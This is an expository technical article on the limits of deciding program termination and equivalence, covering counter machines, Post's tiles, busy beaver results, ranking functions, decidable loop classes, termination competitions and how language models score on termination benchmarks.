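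Equivalence remains undecidable even in a language that guarantees halting. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes a language with five instructions: copy a number, add 1, set to 0, start a loop and end a loop. `LOOP X` fixes its number of passes at the value of X on entry, so a loop that adds 1 to X on every pass doubles X and stops. Every program therefore halts, but F can still be written as an outer loop that runs n times and carries out one step of M on each pass. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) reports that equivalence is undecidable even for programs with loops nested at most two deep, but decidable if no loop contains another.

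This also limits compilers. A compiler that replaced every program with its shortest equivalent would reduce F to the shortest program for the constant 0 exactly when M never halts. Its output would therefore reveal whether M halts, so no such compiler can exist. Meyer and Ritchie similarly prove that no algorithm can find every possible improvement to programs in their own language, where an improvement reduces the number of instructions or the depth of loops without making the program slower.

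Guaranteed halting does make some questions easier. For example, *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) considers whether a program's outputs are all the same. For the always-halting programs it studies, this question is $\Pi_1$-complete, so a search will find two different outputs if they exist. For arbitrary programs, no search can confirm every yes answer, and none can confirm every no answer, because a program without two different outputs might have no output at all.

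### What a finite set of inputs changes

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend building AI systems that always halt. They claim that deciding halting also ensures "the decidability of other non-trivial properties of such systems, especially their alignment". They call a system aligned if a computable judge, which is given each input and output, accepts the system's output on every input.

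F is a counterexample to the claim as stated. F always halts, but a judge that accepts only the output 0 accepts all of F's outputs if and only if M never halts. So no algorithm can decide alignment in this sense for every program that always halts. The same example rules out a general test for refinement, because F refines a specification that allows only the output 0 exactly when M never halts.

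The claim becomes true if the set of possible inputs is also finite, because we can run the system on each input, wait for it to halt and have the judge evaluate the output. Melo and colleagues themselves call alignment decidable but intractable for a neural network with a fixed amount of computation and inputs of $L$ bits, since it has $2^L$ possible inputs. Testing a program that takes two 32-bit numbers on all $2^{64}$ inputs would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

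Both conditions are necessary, as equivalence shows:

| | Infinitely many inputs | Finite set of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary programs | undecidable, and testing can miss differences | undecidable, since N matches Z on all inputs or none |
| Programs that always halt | undecidable, but testing finds every difference | decidable by testing every input |

A fixed limit on the total number of elementary steps has the same effect as a finite input set: only finitely many inputs need to be tried, as with "halts within 1,000 steps". F has no such limit because it runs longer as n grows. For an agent loop, limiting the number of model calls is not enough by itself if the customer's messages and the tool results can be of any length.

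## How counters, words and arithmetic encode a computation

The limits that Turing's and Rice's theorems place on full programming languages also apply to many much simpler systems. These systems can simulate any program, so the halting problem reduces to their own termination problem. We call a reduction an *encoding* when it makes the simpler system reproduce a program's run step by step.

Most encodings start from a Turing machine because it has few parts. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing a symbol (here 0 or 1), a head that stands on one cell, and a finite number of states. A table uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. The machine halts when the table has no entry for the current state and symbol. Turing machines can compute whatever ordinary programs can, so a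 system that can imitate every Turing machine can imitate any program.

### Two counters are enough

A *counter machine* is a finite controller with counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether the counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, split just before the head. The cells to the left of the split form one stack, with the nearest cell on top. The cell under the head and everything to its right form the other, with the head's cell on top. When the head moves right, the machine takes the top symbol off the right stack and puts the symbol it has written on the left one.

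A stack of 0s and 1s can be read as a binary number whose last digit is the top symbol. Putting a symbol $s$ on the stack changes the number from $n$ to $2n+s$. Taking the top symbol off divides $n$ by 2, rounding down, and the remainder is that symbol. Blank cells beyond the written part count as leading 0s, so they don't change the number.

For example, suppose the tape reads 1 0 1 1 and the head is on the third cell. The left stack is binary 10, so L = 2, and the right stack is binary 11, so R = 3. Suppose also that the machine is in state A, where its rule for reading 1 is to write 0, move right and enter state B. The tape then reads 1 0 0 1 with the head on the fourth cell, so L = 4 and R = 1.

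A counter machine can do this arithmetic with a third counter, W. To double L, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from L and adds 2 to W until L is zero, then moves the contents of W back to L. To halve R, it adds 1 to W for every 2 it subtracts from R.

To get from three counters to two, we store L, R and W as exponents in a single number, $2^L 3^R 5^W$. Adding 1 to L multiplies this number by 2, subtracting 1 from R divides it by 3, and R is zero exactly when the number is not divisible by 3. The step from state A to state B then looks like this:

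| Action | L | R | W | $2^L 3^R 5^W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 0 | 108 |
| Take 2 from R, add 1 to W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Take the last 1 from R: the symbol read is 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Move W back to R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Move L to W, doubling it | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1,875 |
| Move W back to L | 4 | 1 | 0 | 48 |

One counter holds the number in the last column, and the other is the workspace for multiplying and dividing. To divide by 3, the controller adds 1 to the workspace for every 3 it subtracts from the main counter. If 1 or 2 is left over, the number was not divisible by 3, and the controller reverses the process to restore the original number. The controller also stores the Turing machine's state and the symbol it has just read.

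The numbers get so large that a 1 on the tape a hundred cells to the left of the head gives a number with more than $10^{29}$ digits. But each step of the Turing machine still takes only finitely many steps of the counter machine, which is enough for the proof. Termination is therefore undecidable even for programs that have two whole-number variables and can only add 1 to them, subtract 1 from them and compare them with zero. A neural network with unlimited precision can also store a stack in a number, and an agent with a file tool can keep the tape in a file.

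With only one counter, halting is decidable. As long as the counter is above zero, the next step depends only on the controller's state, so the controller soon repeats a cycle, and we can calculate whether that cycle ever brings the counter back to zero. Removing the zero test also makes halting decidable, however many counters there are. Counter machines without a zero test are equivalent to *Petri nets*, a common model of concurrent systems. Esparza and Krasotin (2025) note in *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* that deciding whether a Petri net can reach a given configuration is Ackermann-complete. The worst-case running time of any procedure that decides this grows faster than every function computable in Meyer and Ritchie's loop language.

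### Tiles that spell out a run

In 1946 Emil Post described an undecidable puzzle that involves no numbers at all. We have a finite set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, and as many copies of each tile as we like. *Post's correspondence problem* is to decide whether some sequence of tiles spells the same word along the top as along the bottom. Here is a small set:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
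|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | baa |
| 2 | ab | aa |
| 3 | bba | bb |

The sequence 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution. The top reads bba·ab·bba·a, the bottom reads bb·aa·bb·baa, and both are bbaabbbaa.

If a set has a solution, we can find it by trying longer and longer sequences. But no algorithm can recognise every set that has none, because tiles can encode the run of a Turing machine. We first write each configuration of the machine as a word by placing the state just before the symbol under the head. The tape from the example with counters becomes `10A11`, and the next configuration, `100B1`, differs only in the letters around the head.

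The opening tile has `#` on top and `#10A11#` below, so the bottom row is one configuration ahead. For the rows to match, the next tiles must spell `10A11#` along the top. The set has tiles that copy 0, 1 and `#`, but none that copies A. The only tile whose top begins with A1 has `0B` below, as the machine's table requires. The next tiles must therefore be 1/1, 0/0, A1/0B, 1/1 and #/#, which add `100B1#` to the bottom row. The top row now includes the old configuration, and the bottom row is ahead by the new one.

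This continues for as long as the machine runs. Once a halting state appears, tiles with longer words on top than below become usable, and the top row can catch up with the bottom. A solution therefore exists if and only if the machine halts. The full construction also needs tiles for moves to the left and for blank cells at the ends, and a way to force the opening tile to come first. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that the problem is undecidable for sets of five tiles, though it is decidable for sets of two.

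Post's problem is convenient for proving that other problems about words are undecidable. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for generating strings, of the kind usually used to define a programming language's syntax. Two grammars are equivalent if they generate the same strings. For a given set of tiles, a string such as `bbaabbbaa1323` consists of a word followed by a list of tile numbers in reverse order. The string is top-correct if the listed tiles spell the word along the top, and bottom-correct if they spell it along the bottom. This example is both because 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution, but if a set of tiles has no solution, no string is both.

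We can write a grammar that generates every string that fails at least one of the two tests. The reverse order makes this possible, because a grammar can then match words with tile numbers by working inwards from both ends. This grammar is equivalent to one that generates all strings of the same letters and digits if and only if the tiles have no solution, so equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable. An algorithm can always determine whether a grammar generates a given string. As with programs that always halt, a search will therefore find any difference between two grammars, but no search can confirm every equivalence.

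Esparza and Krasotin apply the word encoding to *regular model checking*, a technique for verifying protocols that must work for any number of processes. The technique represents each configuration of the whole system as a word and each step as a change that a finite automaton can check. A Turing machine's step is such a change, so the interesting questions about these systems are undecidable in general. They then suppose that we already have an automaton that describes exactly which configurations can lead to which. We can then quickly decide the safety question of whether some run reaches a bad configuration, but the liveness question of whether every run reaches a good one remains undecidable.

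### Generalised Collatz functions

John Conway showed in 1972 that we can do without the counters too and instead apply one function to a number repeatedly. He modelled his approach on the *Collatz function*, which takes $n$ to $n/2$ if $n$ is even and to $3n+1$ if it is odd. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A *generalised Collatz function* chooses between a few simple formulas according to the remainder when $n$ is divided by some fixed number $m$.

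We can turn a counter machine into a generalised Collatz function by giving each state its own prime, for instance 7 for A and 11 for B. State A with the number 108 then becomes 7 × 108 = 756. The instruction "in state A, if R is above zero, subtract 1 from R and go to B" becomes "if $n$ is divisible by 21, multiply it by 11/21", which turns 756 into 396, or $11 \times 2^2 \times 3^2$. If $m$ is the product of all the primes in use, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $m$ determines which of them divide $n$, and so which fraction to apply. We can also make the machine empty its counters before it halts and give its final state no prime, so that the sequence reaches 1 if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every generalised Collatz function and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1.

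We can't conclude anything about the original conjecture from this, because Conway ruled out a method that works for the whole family, and the Collatz function is only one member. Some other members are easy, such as the function that halves even numbers and adds 1 to odd ones. It always reaches 1, because from any odd number above 1, two steps lead to a smaller number. If the Collatz conjecture is true, a program that prints "yes" for every starting number correctly decides which ones reach 1. Encoding a universal machine gives a particular function for which no algorithm can decide which starting numbers reach 1, but nobody has shown that the Collatz function is such a function.

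### The busy beaver problem

An encoded machine can be enormous, which leaves open whether small programs are ever hard. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, makes it possible to measure this. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols takes before halting, among those that do halt when started on a blank tape. (Some authors count the 1s left on the tape instead.)

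If we knew BB($n$), we could decide whether any $n$-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB($n$) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. So no algorithm can compute BB($n$) for every $n$. Each value is still a fixed integer, and people have proved the first five: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

A machine with few states can encode a famous open problem. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving the value of BB(25) would therefore require settling Goldbach's conjecture. Similarly, a 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

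### How the five-state case was settled

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. No one had yet shown that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. An online collaboration called bbchallenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, proved it in 2024. Most of its contributors had no academic affiliation.

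There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but many differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then tries every way of filling that entry, skipping tables that differ only in the names of the states, and repeats the process for each new table. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

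The collaborators wrote *deciders*, programs that each test whether the machines in a large family halt and may return "unknown". The halting machines were easy, since a computer can run them to the end. For the others, most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Such a set is an invariant, like "x is odd" for the loop that subtracts 2. One such technique, improved from a 2003 program by Georgi Georgiev, settled slightly over 99.87% of the machines that don't fall into simple loops.

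All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a repeating loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so a step-by-step simulation could not have reached the loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

A contributor known as mxdys assembled the complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant (since renamed Rocq) that checks every step of a formal proof. The Coq code proves that the deciders are correct, then generates all 181,385,789 machines and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. Brady's 1983 proof for four states was much harder to check, because he examined the last machines by reading long printouts of their runs until he was satisfied that they would never stop.

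The halting problem is unsolvable in general, but settling it for five-state Turing machines took only 13 special arguments. We can't infer from this how often a verifier would fail on ordinary software, because most of these machines do nothing useful and all start from a blank tape.

### The six-state case

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to check, and some run extraordinarily long before halting. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a bound from 2022 was already too large to write out in decimal, even with a digit on every atom in the universe, and that a contributor broke the record twice within nine days in June 2025. Blanchard and colleagues give the resulting lower bound as $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$, a tower of powers of 2 ($2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. People can establish that such machines halt only by proving rules that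 summarise vast numbers of steps.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 six-state machines whose halting nobody had settled as of 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if we count machines separately even when settling one is known to settle the other. The wiki's first count was 1,326 at the end of December 2025, so it more than halved in ten months. BusyBeaverWiki's September bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. Contributors post these lists without independent verification, and the Rocq proof for six states is still partial.

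Some of the remaining machines are *Cryptids*, whose halting depends on what looks like a hard open problem in mathematics. The best known is Antihydra, which contributors identified in June 2024. Its behaviour reduces to repeatedly updating a number that starts at 8 and a tally that starts at 0. At each step, the machine adds 2 to the tally if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the number is odd when the tally is 0. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and the tally at those points is 0, 2, 4, 6, 5. So the machine halts if and only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

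If the sequence's odd and even numbers were as unpredictable as coin tosses, the tally would rise by an average of half a point per step. On that assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than 1 in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$. But nobody can prove that the sequence behaves this way, and they warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does. Another Cryptid has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

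Researchers discovered the Collatz-like arithmetic in these machines by studying their runs, working in the opposite direction from Conway, since nobody had designed the machines to behave this way. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, automated this with a system built on Google's Gemini model. For each of eleven six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis, the system found a Collatz-like description and proved in Lean, another proof assistant, that the machine halts if and only if the described sequence does. They call these machines Cryptids only provisionally, because the busy beaver community also requires evidence that the underlying problem is hard. They also caution that Conway's theorem doesn't show that any particular Cryptid's halting is impossible to prove or disprove.

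### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For some larger machines, we know that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory on which most of mathematics rests, cannot settle whether they halt. The usual example is a machine that searches through all the proofs ZFC allows and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove that it does. If ZFC is also sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either, so the question is *independent* of ZFC. ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB($n$) when $n$ is the number of states in such a machine, since running the machine for BB($n$) steps would settle the question.

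Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built an explicit machine with 7,910 states, but their argument depends on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Later designs avoid this dependence. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists machines with 748 states from later in 2016 and 432 from August 2025, then four successively smaller ones within ten days in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced the smallest one listed, with 215 states, on 21 October 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude model to formalise the proof in Rocq.

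The smallest $n$ for which ZFC cannot determine BB($n$) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20. Even the 215-state machine is a short program, with a table of only 430 entries.

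## Proving that a program terminates

Termination is easier to determine for most programs people write than for a machine that searches for contradictions in ZFC, because the programmer had some reason to expect each loop to stop. A ranking function formalizes that reason as a proof that the loop terminates.

### Ranking functions

The value of a ranking function must fall on every pass through a loop and must not be able to fall forever, so the function usually gives each state a whole number that is never negative when a pass begins. If the number starts at 10, the loop can make at most 11 passes, because a twelfth would begin below zero. Fractions such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on can fall forever without going below zero, so a measure with fractional values works only if every pass lowers it by at least some fixed amount.

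Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two non-negative whole numbers:

```
while b ≠ 0:
    (a, b) := (b, a mod b)
```

Starting from (48, 18), the pairs are (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. The ranking function is b, because each pass replaces b with `a mod b`, which is always smaller than b and never negative. This proves only that the loop stops, not that the answer is the greatest common divisor. The ranking function also gives a very loose bound on the running time. If b is a million, the bound is a million passes, but the algorithm never needs more than about 30.

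Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* that every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, such as the number of loop passes remaining. But computing that number for an arbitrary loop is as hard as deciding whether the loop stops, so tools search only for functions of some simple form. The simplest is a *linear* function, such as $2x - y + 3$, which adds fixed multiples of the variables and a constant.

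### A loop that needs two phases

Li and colleagues give a short loop that always stops but has no linear ranking function if x and y can be any integers:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x − y
    y := y + 1
```

Suppose $f(x,y) = ax + by + c$ were a ranking function. One pass lowers it by

$$f(x,y) - f(x-y,\,y+1) = ay - b,$$

which must be positive for every integer $y$. If $a$ is not zero, some integer $y$ makes $ay$ less than or equal to $b$, so the function fails to fall on that pass. If $a$ is zero, then $b$ must be negative, and $f$ is below zero whenever $y$ is large enough, even though the loop may still be running.

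The loop stops because it has two phases. While y is zero or negative, x may grow, but y rises by 1 on each pass and eventually becomes positive. From then on, each pass lowers x by at least 1. We can express this as the pair $(-y,\ x)$, where $-y$ is the measure until it drops below zero and x is the measure afterwards. Here is the run from x = 3 and y = −2:

| x | y | Measure in use |
|---|---|---|
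| 3 | −2 | −y = 2 |
| 5 | −1 | −y = 1 |
| 6 | 0 | −y = 0 |
| 6 | 1 | x = 6 |
| 5 | 2 | x = 5 |
| 3 | 3 | x = 3 |
| 0 | 4 | the loop has stopped |

This proof is about mathematical integers. In a C program with 32-bit integers, a very negative y could push x past the largest value it can hold, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then. Li and colleagues leave overflow to a separate check.

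### Finding linear ranking functions

In 2004, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko showed how to find a linear ranking function by *linear programming*, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Take this loop:

```
while x > y:
    x := x − 1
    y := y + 1
```

We look for numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make $ax + by + c$ a ranking function. One pass through the loop lowers this function by $a - b$, so we require $a - b \ge 1$. The function must also be non-negative for every $x$ and $y$ with $x - y - 1 \ge 0$, which is an infinite number of conditions.

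Farkas' lemma, a theorem from 1902, reduces these to a few equations. If a system of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from it exactly when we can get it by adding up non-negative multiples of the given ones and a non-negative constant. So there must be numbers $\lambda \ge 0$ and $d \ge 0$ with

$$ax + by + c = \lambda(x - y - 1) + d.$$

Matching the coefficients gives $a = \lambda$, $b = -\lambda$ and $c = d - \lambda$. The requirement $a - b \ge 1$ becomes $2\lambda \ge 1$. One solution is $\lambda = 1$ and $d = 1$, which gives the ranking function $x - y$.

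The method takes polynomial time. If a loop has one path through its body and its variables are rational or real, the method finds a linear ranking function whenever one exists. If the variables are integers, it can miss functions that work only at integer points. Deciding whether a linear ranking function exists is then coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

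In *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs*, Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine (2025) describe this approach as replacing "does the loop terminate?" with "can this kind of proof show that it terminates?", which is often decidable when the original question is not. A "no" to the second question doesn't mean that the loop runs forever, since the two-phase loop gets a "no" but always stops.

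### Combining several measures

A *lexicographic* ranking function is a list of measures that we compare like words in a dictionary. Each pass must lower some measure in the list without changing those before it, though it may raise those after it. The list cannot fall forever, because the first measure can fall only finitely many times, after which the second can fall only finitely many times, and so on. The pair $(\max(1-y, 0),\ x)$ is a lexicographic ranking function for the two-phase loop.

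These lists can prove that a program terminates even if its number of steps has no bound when it starts. Suppose a program works through a stack of orders, and the user enters the number of items to inspect at the start of each one. The pair (orders left, items left) falls at every step. But the user can always enter a larger number, so we can't calculate a maximum number of steps from the initial stack. Tools often build such a list by solving a series of linear programs. At each stage, the tool finds a function that never rises on any branch of the loop and falls on at least one. It then sets aside the branches where the function falls and repeats the search for the rest.

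In another paper from 2004, Podelski and Rybalchenko proposed *transition invariants*, which combine measures without putting them in order. To prove termination, one has to show that between any earlier and any later state of a run, at least one measure from a fixed finite list has fallen. If a run were infinite, we could label each pair of its states with a measure that fell between them. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite sequence of these states would have the same label on every pair. That measure would then fall forever, which is impossible.

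The proof must compare states that are more than one step apart, as well as consecutive ones. For example, a program that keeps moving one coin back and forth between two boxes never stops, even though every step lowers the count in one box or the other. After two steps, neither count has fallen. Ben-Amram and colleagues explain that, in practice, the technique splits a termination proof into smaller proofs for the different cycles in a program.

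*Size-change termination*, which Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced in 2001, applies a similar idea to recursive functions. For each call, the analysis records only which arguments get smaller and which get no larger. Consider a function f(x, y) on non-negative whole numbers that returns if x or y is 0 and otherwise calls f(y, x − 1). From (3, 9), the calls are (9, 2), (2, 8), (8, 1), (1, 7) and (7, 0). Neither argument gets smaller at every call, but each value loses 1 on every second call as it moves between the two positions.

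A program passes the test if every endless sequence of calls would make some value fall infinitely often. An algorithm can always decide whether a program passes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The test ignores the conditions under which calls happen, so it rejects some programs that terminate.

### Proving that a program runs forever

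To prove that a program can run forever, we can look for a *recurrent set*, a term that Ashutosh Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2008. It is a set of states that includes at least one state the program can reach and no final state. From every state in the set, the program can take a step that stays in the set. For the loop that subtracts 2 from x until x is 0, the odd numbers form a recurrent set. If a program takes outside input, each state in the set needs only some input that keeps the program in the set.

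A run that returns to an earlier state gives a recurrent set immediately, namely the states on the cycle. Other runs never repeat a state. Ben-Amram and colleagues discuss this example, which comes from Mark Braverman:

```
while 4x − 5y ≥ 1:
    (x, y) := (2x + 4y, 4x)
```

From (9, 7) it goes to (46, 36), then (236, 184), and the numbers keep growing. One recurrent set consists of all pairs of positive whole numbers with $5y < 4x$ and $3x < 4y$. The pair (9, 7) is in it, because 35 < 36 and 27 < 28. Any pair in the set satisfies the loop condition, because $4x - 5y$ is a whole number above zero. If $(x', y')$ is the next pair, then

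$$4x' - 5y' = 4(4y - 3x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 4y' - 3x' = 2(5x - 6y) > 0.$$

The last inequality holds because $4x > 5y$ implies $5x > 6.25y$. So the next pair is also in the set, and the loop never stops. Checking this takes a few lines of algebra, but a tool first has to find the two inequalities that define the set.

### Classes with a decision procedure

For some kinds of program, an algorithm can always correctly decide whether the program terminates, so we don't have to rely on a search that might fail. The computation required depends heavily on whether we ask about one starting point or all of them.

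| Kind of program | Starting point | Cost of deciding termination |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state, with $n$ bits of memory | one or all | a search through up to $2^n$ states |
| Pushdown | one | polynomial in the number of rules |
| Petri net | one | memory exponential in the size of the net |
| Petri net | all | polynomial time |
| Single-path linear loop | all | exponential time |
| Single-path linear loop | one | no procedure known |

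A *pushdown program* has finite data and a call stack of any depth, so it can model recursion. The stack can grow forever without any state repeating, but until a function returns, the next step depends only on the data and the top of the stack. Any infinite run therefore contains a stretch that begins and ends with the same data and top entry and never touches the stack below that entry. A procedure can search for such a stretch because there are only finitely many combinations of data and top entry. There can still be many of them, since a program with $n$ yes-or-no variables has up to $2^n$ combinations of their values.

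Petri nets behave like counter machines without a zero test. It is easier to check whether a net terminates from every starting point than from one given starting point. A net can run forever from some starting point if and only if there is a collection of its steps, with repeats allowed, whose combined effect lowers no counter. The net can repeat such a collection forever if its counters start high enough. Conversely, every infinite run contains two moments such that no counter is lower at the later one, and the steps between them form such a collection. Linear programming can find the collection. For one given starting point, we also have to know whether the net can make its counters high enough.

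A *single-path linear loop* has no branches in its body. It runs while certain linear inequalities hold, and each pass replaces every variable with a fixed linear combination of the variables plus a constant. Ashish Tiwari proved in 2004 that termination from every starting point is decidable if the variables are real numbers. Mark Braverman proved the same for rational numbers in 2006, and Mehran Hosseini, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell for integers in 2019. Each case needed its own proof because whether a loop always terminates can depend on which numbers are allowed. For example, `while x ≥ 0: x := −2x + 1` stops from every integer but runs forever from 1/3, because each pass leaves x at 1/3.

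The procedures decide termination based on how the loop condition behaves in the long run. After $n$ passes, the quantity that the condition tests is a sum of terms that grow or shrink like $\lambda^n$, where each $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the update. The eigenvalues describe how the update stretches different directions. From most starting points, the fastest-growing terms determine whether the condition eventually fails.

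*On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* (2014) notes that termination becomes undecidable if the loop's update can use different linear formulas in different regions, as a generalised Collatz function does for different remainders. Ben-Amram and colleagues list decidability as an open problem for loops whose body gives inequalities, such as "the new x is at most the old x", instead of exact values. Researchers have settled only special cases, including loops with two variables.

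### The Skolem and Positivity problems

Deciding whether a linear loop stops from a given starting point requires answering an old question in number theory. In a *linear recurrence sequence*, each term is a fixed combination of the previous few, such as the sum of the last two in the Fibonacci sequence. The *Positivity problem* is to decide whether every term is positive, and the *Skolem problem* is to decide whether some term is zero. A linear loop can compute such a sequence and continue for as long as the terms are positive, so a procedure that decides whether these loops stop would also solve the Positivity problem.

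A solution to the Positivity problem would also solve the Skolem problem. The squares of the terms form another linear recurrence sequence, and they are all positive exactly when no term is zero.

In another loop that Ben-Amram and colleagues discuss, we can write the loop condition as

$$5^n(1 + \cos n\theta) \ge 2^{n-1},$$

where $\cos\theta = -3/5$ and $n$ starts at 2 and rises by 1 with each pass. Since $5^n$ grows much faster than $2^{n-1}$, the loop stops only if $1 + \cos n\theta$ is extremely close to 0 for some $n$. It gets as close to 0 as we like if we wait long enough, so we need to know how quickly it can do so. A theorem of Alan Baker limits this enough to settle the question here, but no known theorem handles all loops with more variables.

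Researchers have solved the Positivity problem for sequences in which each term depends on at most five earlier ones, and this result settles halting for integer linear loops with up to four variables. They have solved the Skolem problem for sequences in which each term depends on at most four earlier ones. Both problems remain open in general. Ben-Amram and colleagues say that work by Ouaknine and Worrell suggests that solving the general Positivity problem will require major breakthroughs in number theory.

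The procedures for all starting points avoid this difficulty. If a borderline starting point like the one in the example leads to an endless run, then a nearby point that isn't borderline does too. The procedures can find that nearby point, so they never have to decide whether the program terminates from the borderline one.

### Languages in which every program stops

Language designers can also make programmers supply the termination argument. Meyer and Ritchie's loop language guarantees halting by fixing the number of passes when a loop starts, but this rules out some useful recursion. The language can't express the Ackermann function, for example, which halts on every input but grows too fast to compute with any fixed depth of nested loops.

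Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean are more permissive. In their ordinary mode, they accept a recursive function if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of its input, such as the rest of a list. Otherwise, the programmer must supply a measure and a proof that it decreases with each call. To define Euclid's algorithm on `a` and `b`, a programmer can give `b` as the measure and prove that `a mod b` is smaller than `b`. Both systems accept the Ackermann function with its pair of arguments, compared in dictionary order, as the measure.

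These systems need termination to keep their logic consistent. If they accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 as an ordinary function, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1.

Such a language excludes any function whose termination nobody has proved. A programmer can't define a function that searches for the next pair of twin primes above n, or one that follows the Collatz sequence until it reaches 1, without first proving an open conjecture. Programmers usually get around this by adding a step limit as an extra argument, but the function may then return "no answer yet". Servers and other programs meant to run forever need a different guarantee: that they always produce the next piece of output after finitely many steps.

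### Results from the two competitions

Most software is written in languages without these restrictions, so tools have to find the termination argument themselves. PROTON ranked first in the termination category of SV-COMP (2026), followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. UAutomizer proves termination by analysing a program's cycles, and AProVE translates the program into simpler rules over integers.

According to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026), PROTON looks for recurring states, which prove non-termination, and otherwise relies on "high-confidence" termination checks from another tool, VeriFuzz. Those checks fall short of proof, and SV-COMP doesn't require a confirmed certificate for a "terminates" answer, so PROTON's first place doesn't show how many of these programs it proved to terminate.

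The Termination Competition, a separate yearly event, covers both ordinary programs and more abstract systems. Frohn (2026), in *termCOMP ’26*, reports that AProVE, combined with KoAT and LoAT, won the category for C programs by 12 points. In the category for programs over integers, T2 and iRankFinder were tied before the last example, which T2 won, and the top four tools finished within 25 points of each other. Golem, also in that category, solved 459 more examples than the year before.

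Frohn also reports errors by established tools. VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers on one integer program, and the organisers couldn't determine which was right. In a category for string rewriting, where a program repeatedly replaces one piece of text with another, the competition added 16 examples that were meant to run forever without repeating a pattern. The tools left 11 unsolved, and AProVE produced a faulty termination proof for another.

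### Language models and termination

Sultan and colleagues tested whether language models can compete with these tools. They gave several models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, about two thirds of which terminate. For each program, a model had to answer "terminates" (on every input), "can run forever" or "unknown". If it answered "can run forever", it also had to provide a graph of an infinite run as a certificate, which UAutomizer checked. The study used SV-COMP's scoring rule, so a correct "terminates" earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 32. A wrong "can run forever" lost 16 points, and a correct one earned 1 point only if the certificate was valid.

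The researchers used ten answers from each model for each program and counted a verdict only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Of the tools in SV-COMP 2025, only PROTON scored higher. Voting matters most for weaker models, since a single wrong answer can cancel the points from 16 correct ones. It raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 225 to 2,895.

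The scores measure correct verdicts much more than proofs, because a correct answer of "terminates" earned two points without any supporting argument. A model gains points on average by answering "terminates" whenever its chance of being right is above 16 in 17, or about 94%. Random guessing therefore loses points on average, but a well-calibrated model can score highly without proving that any program terminates.

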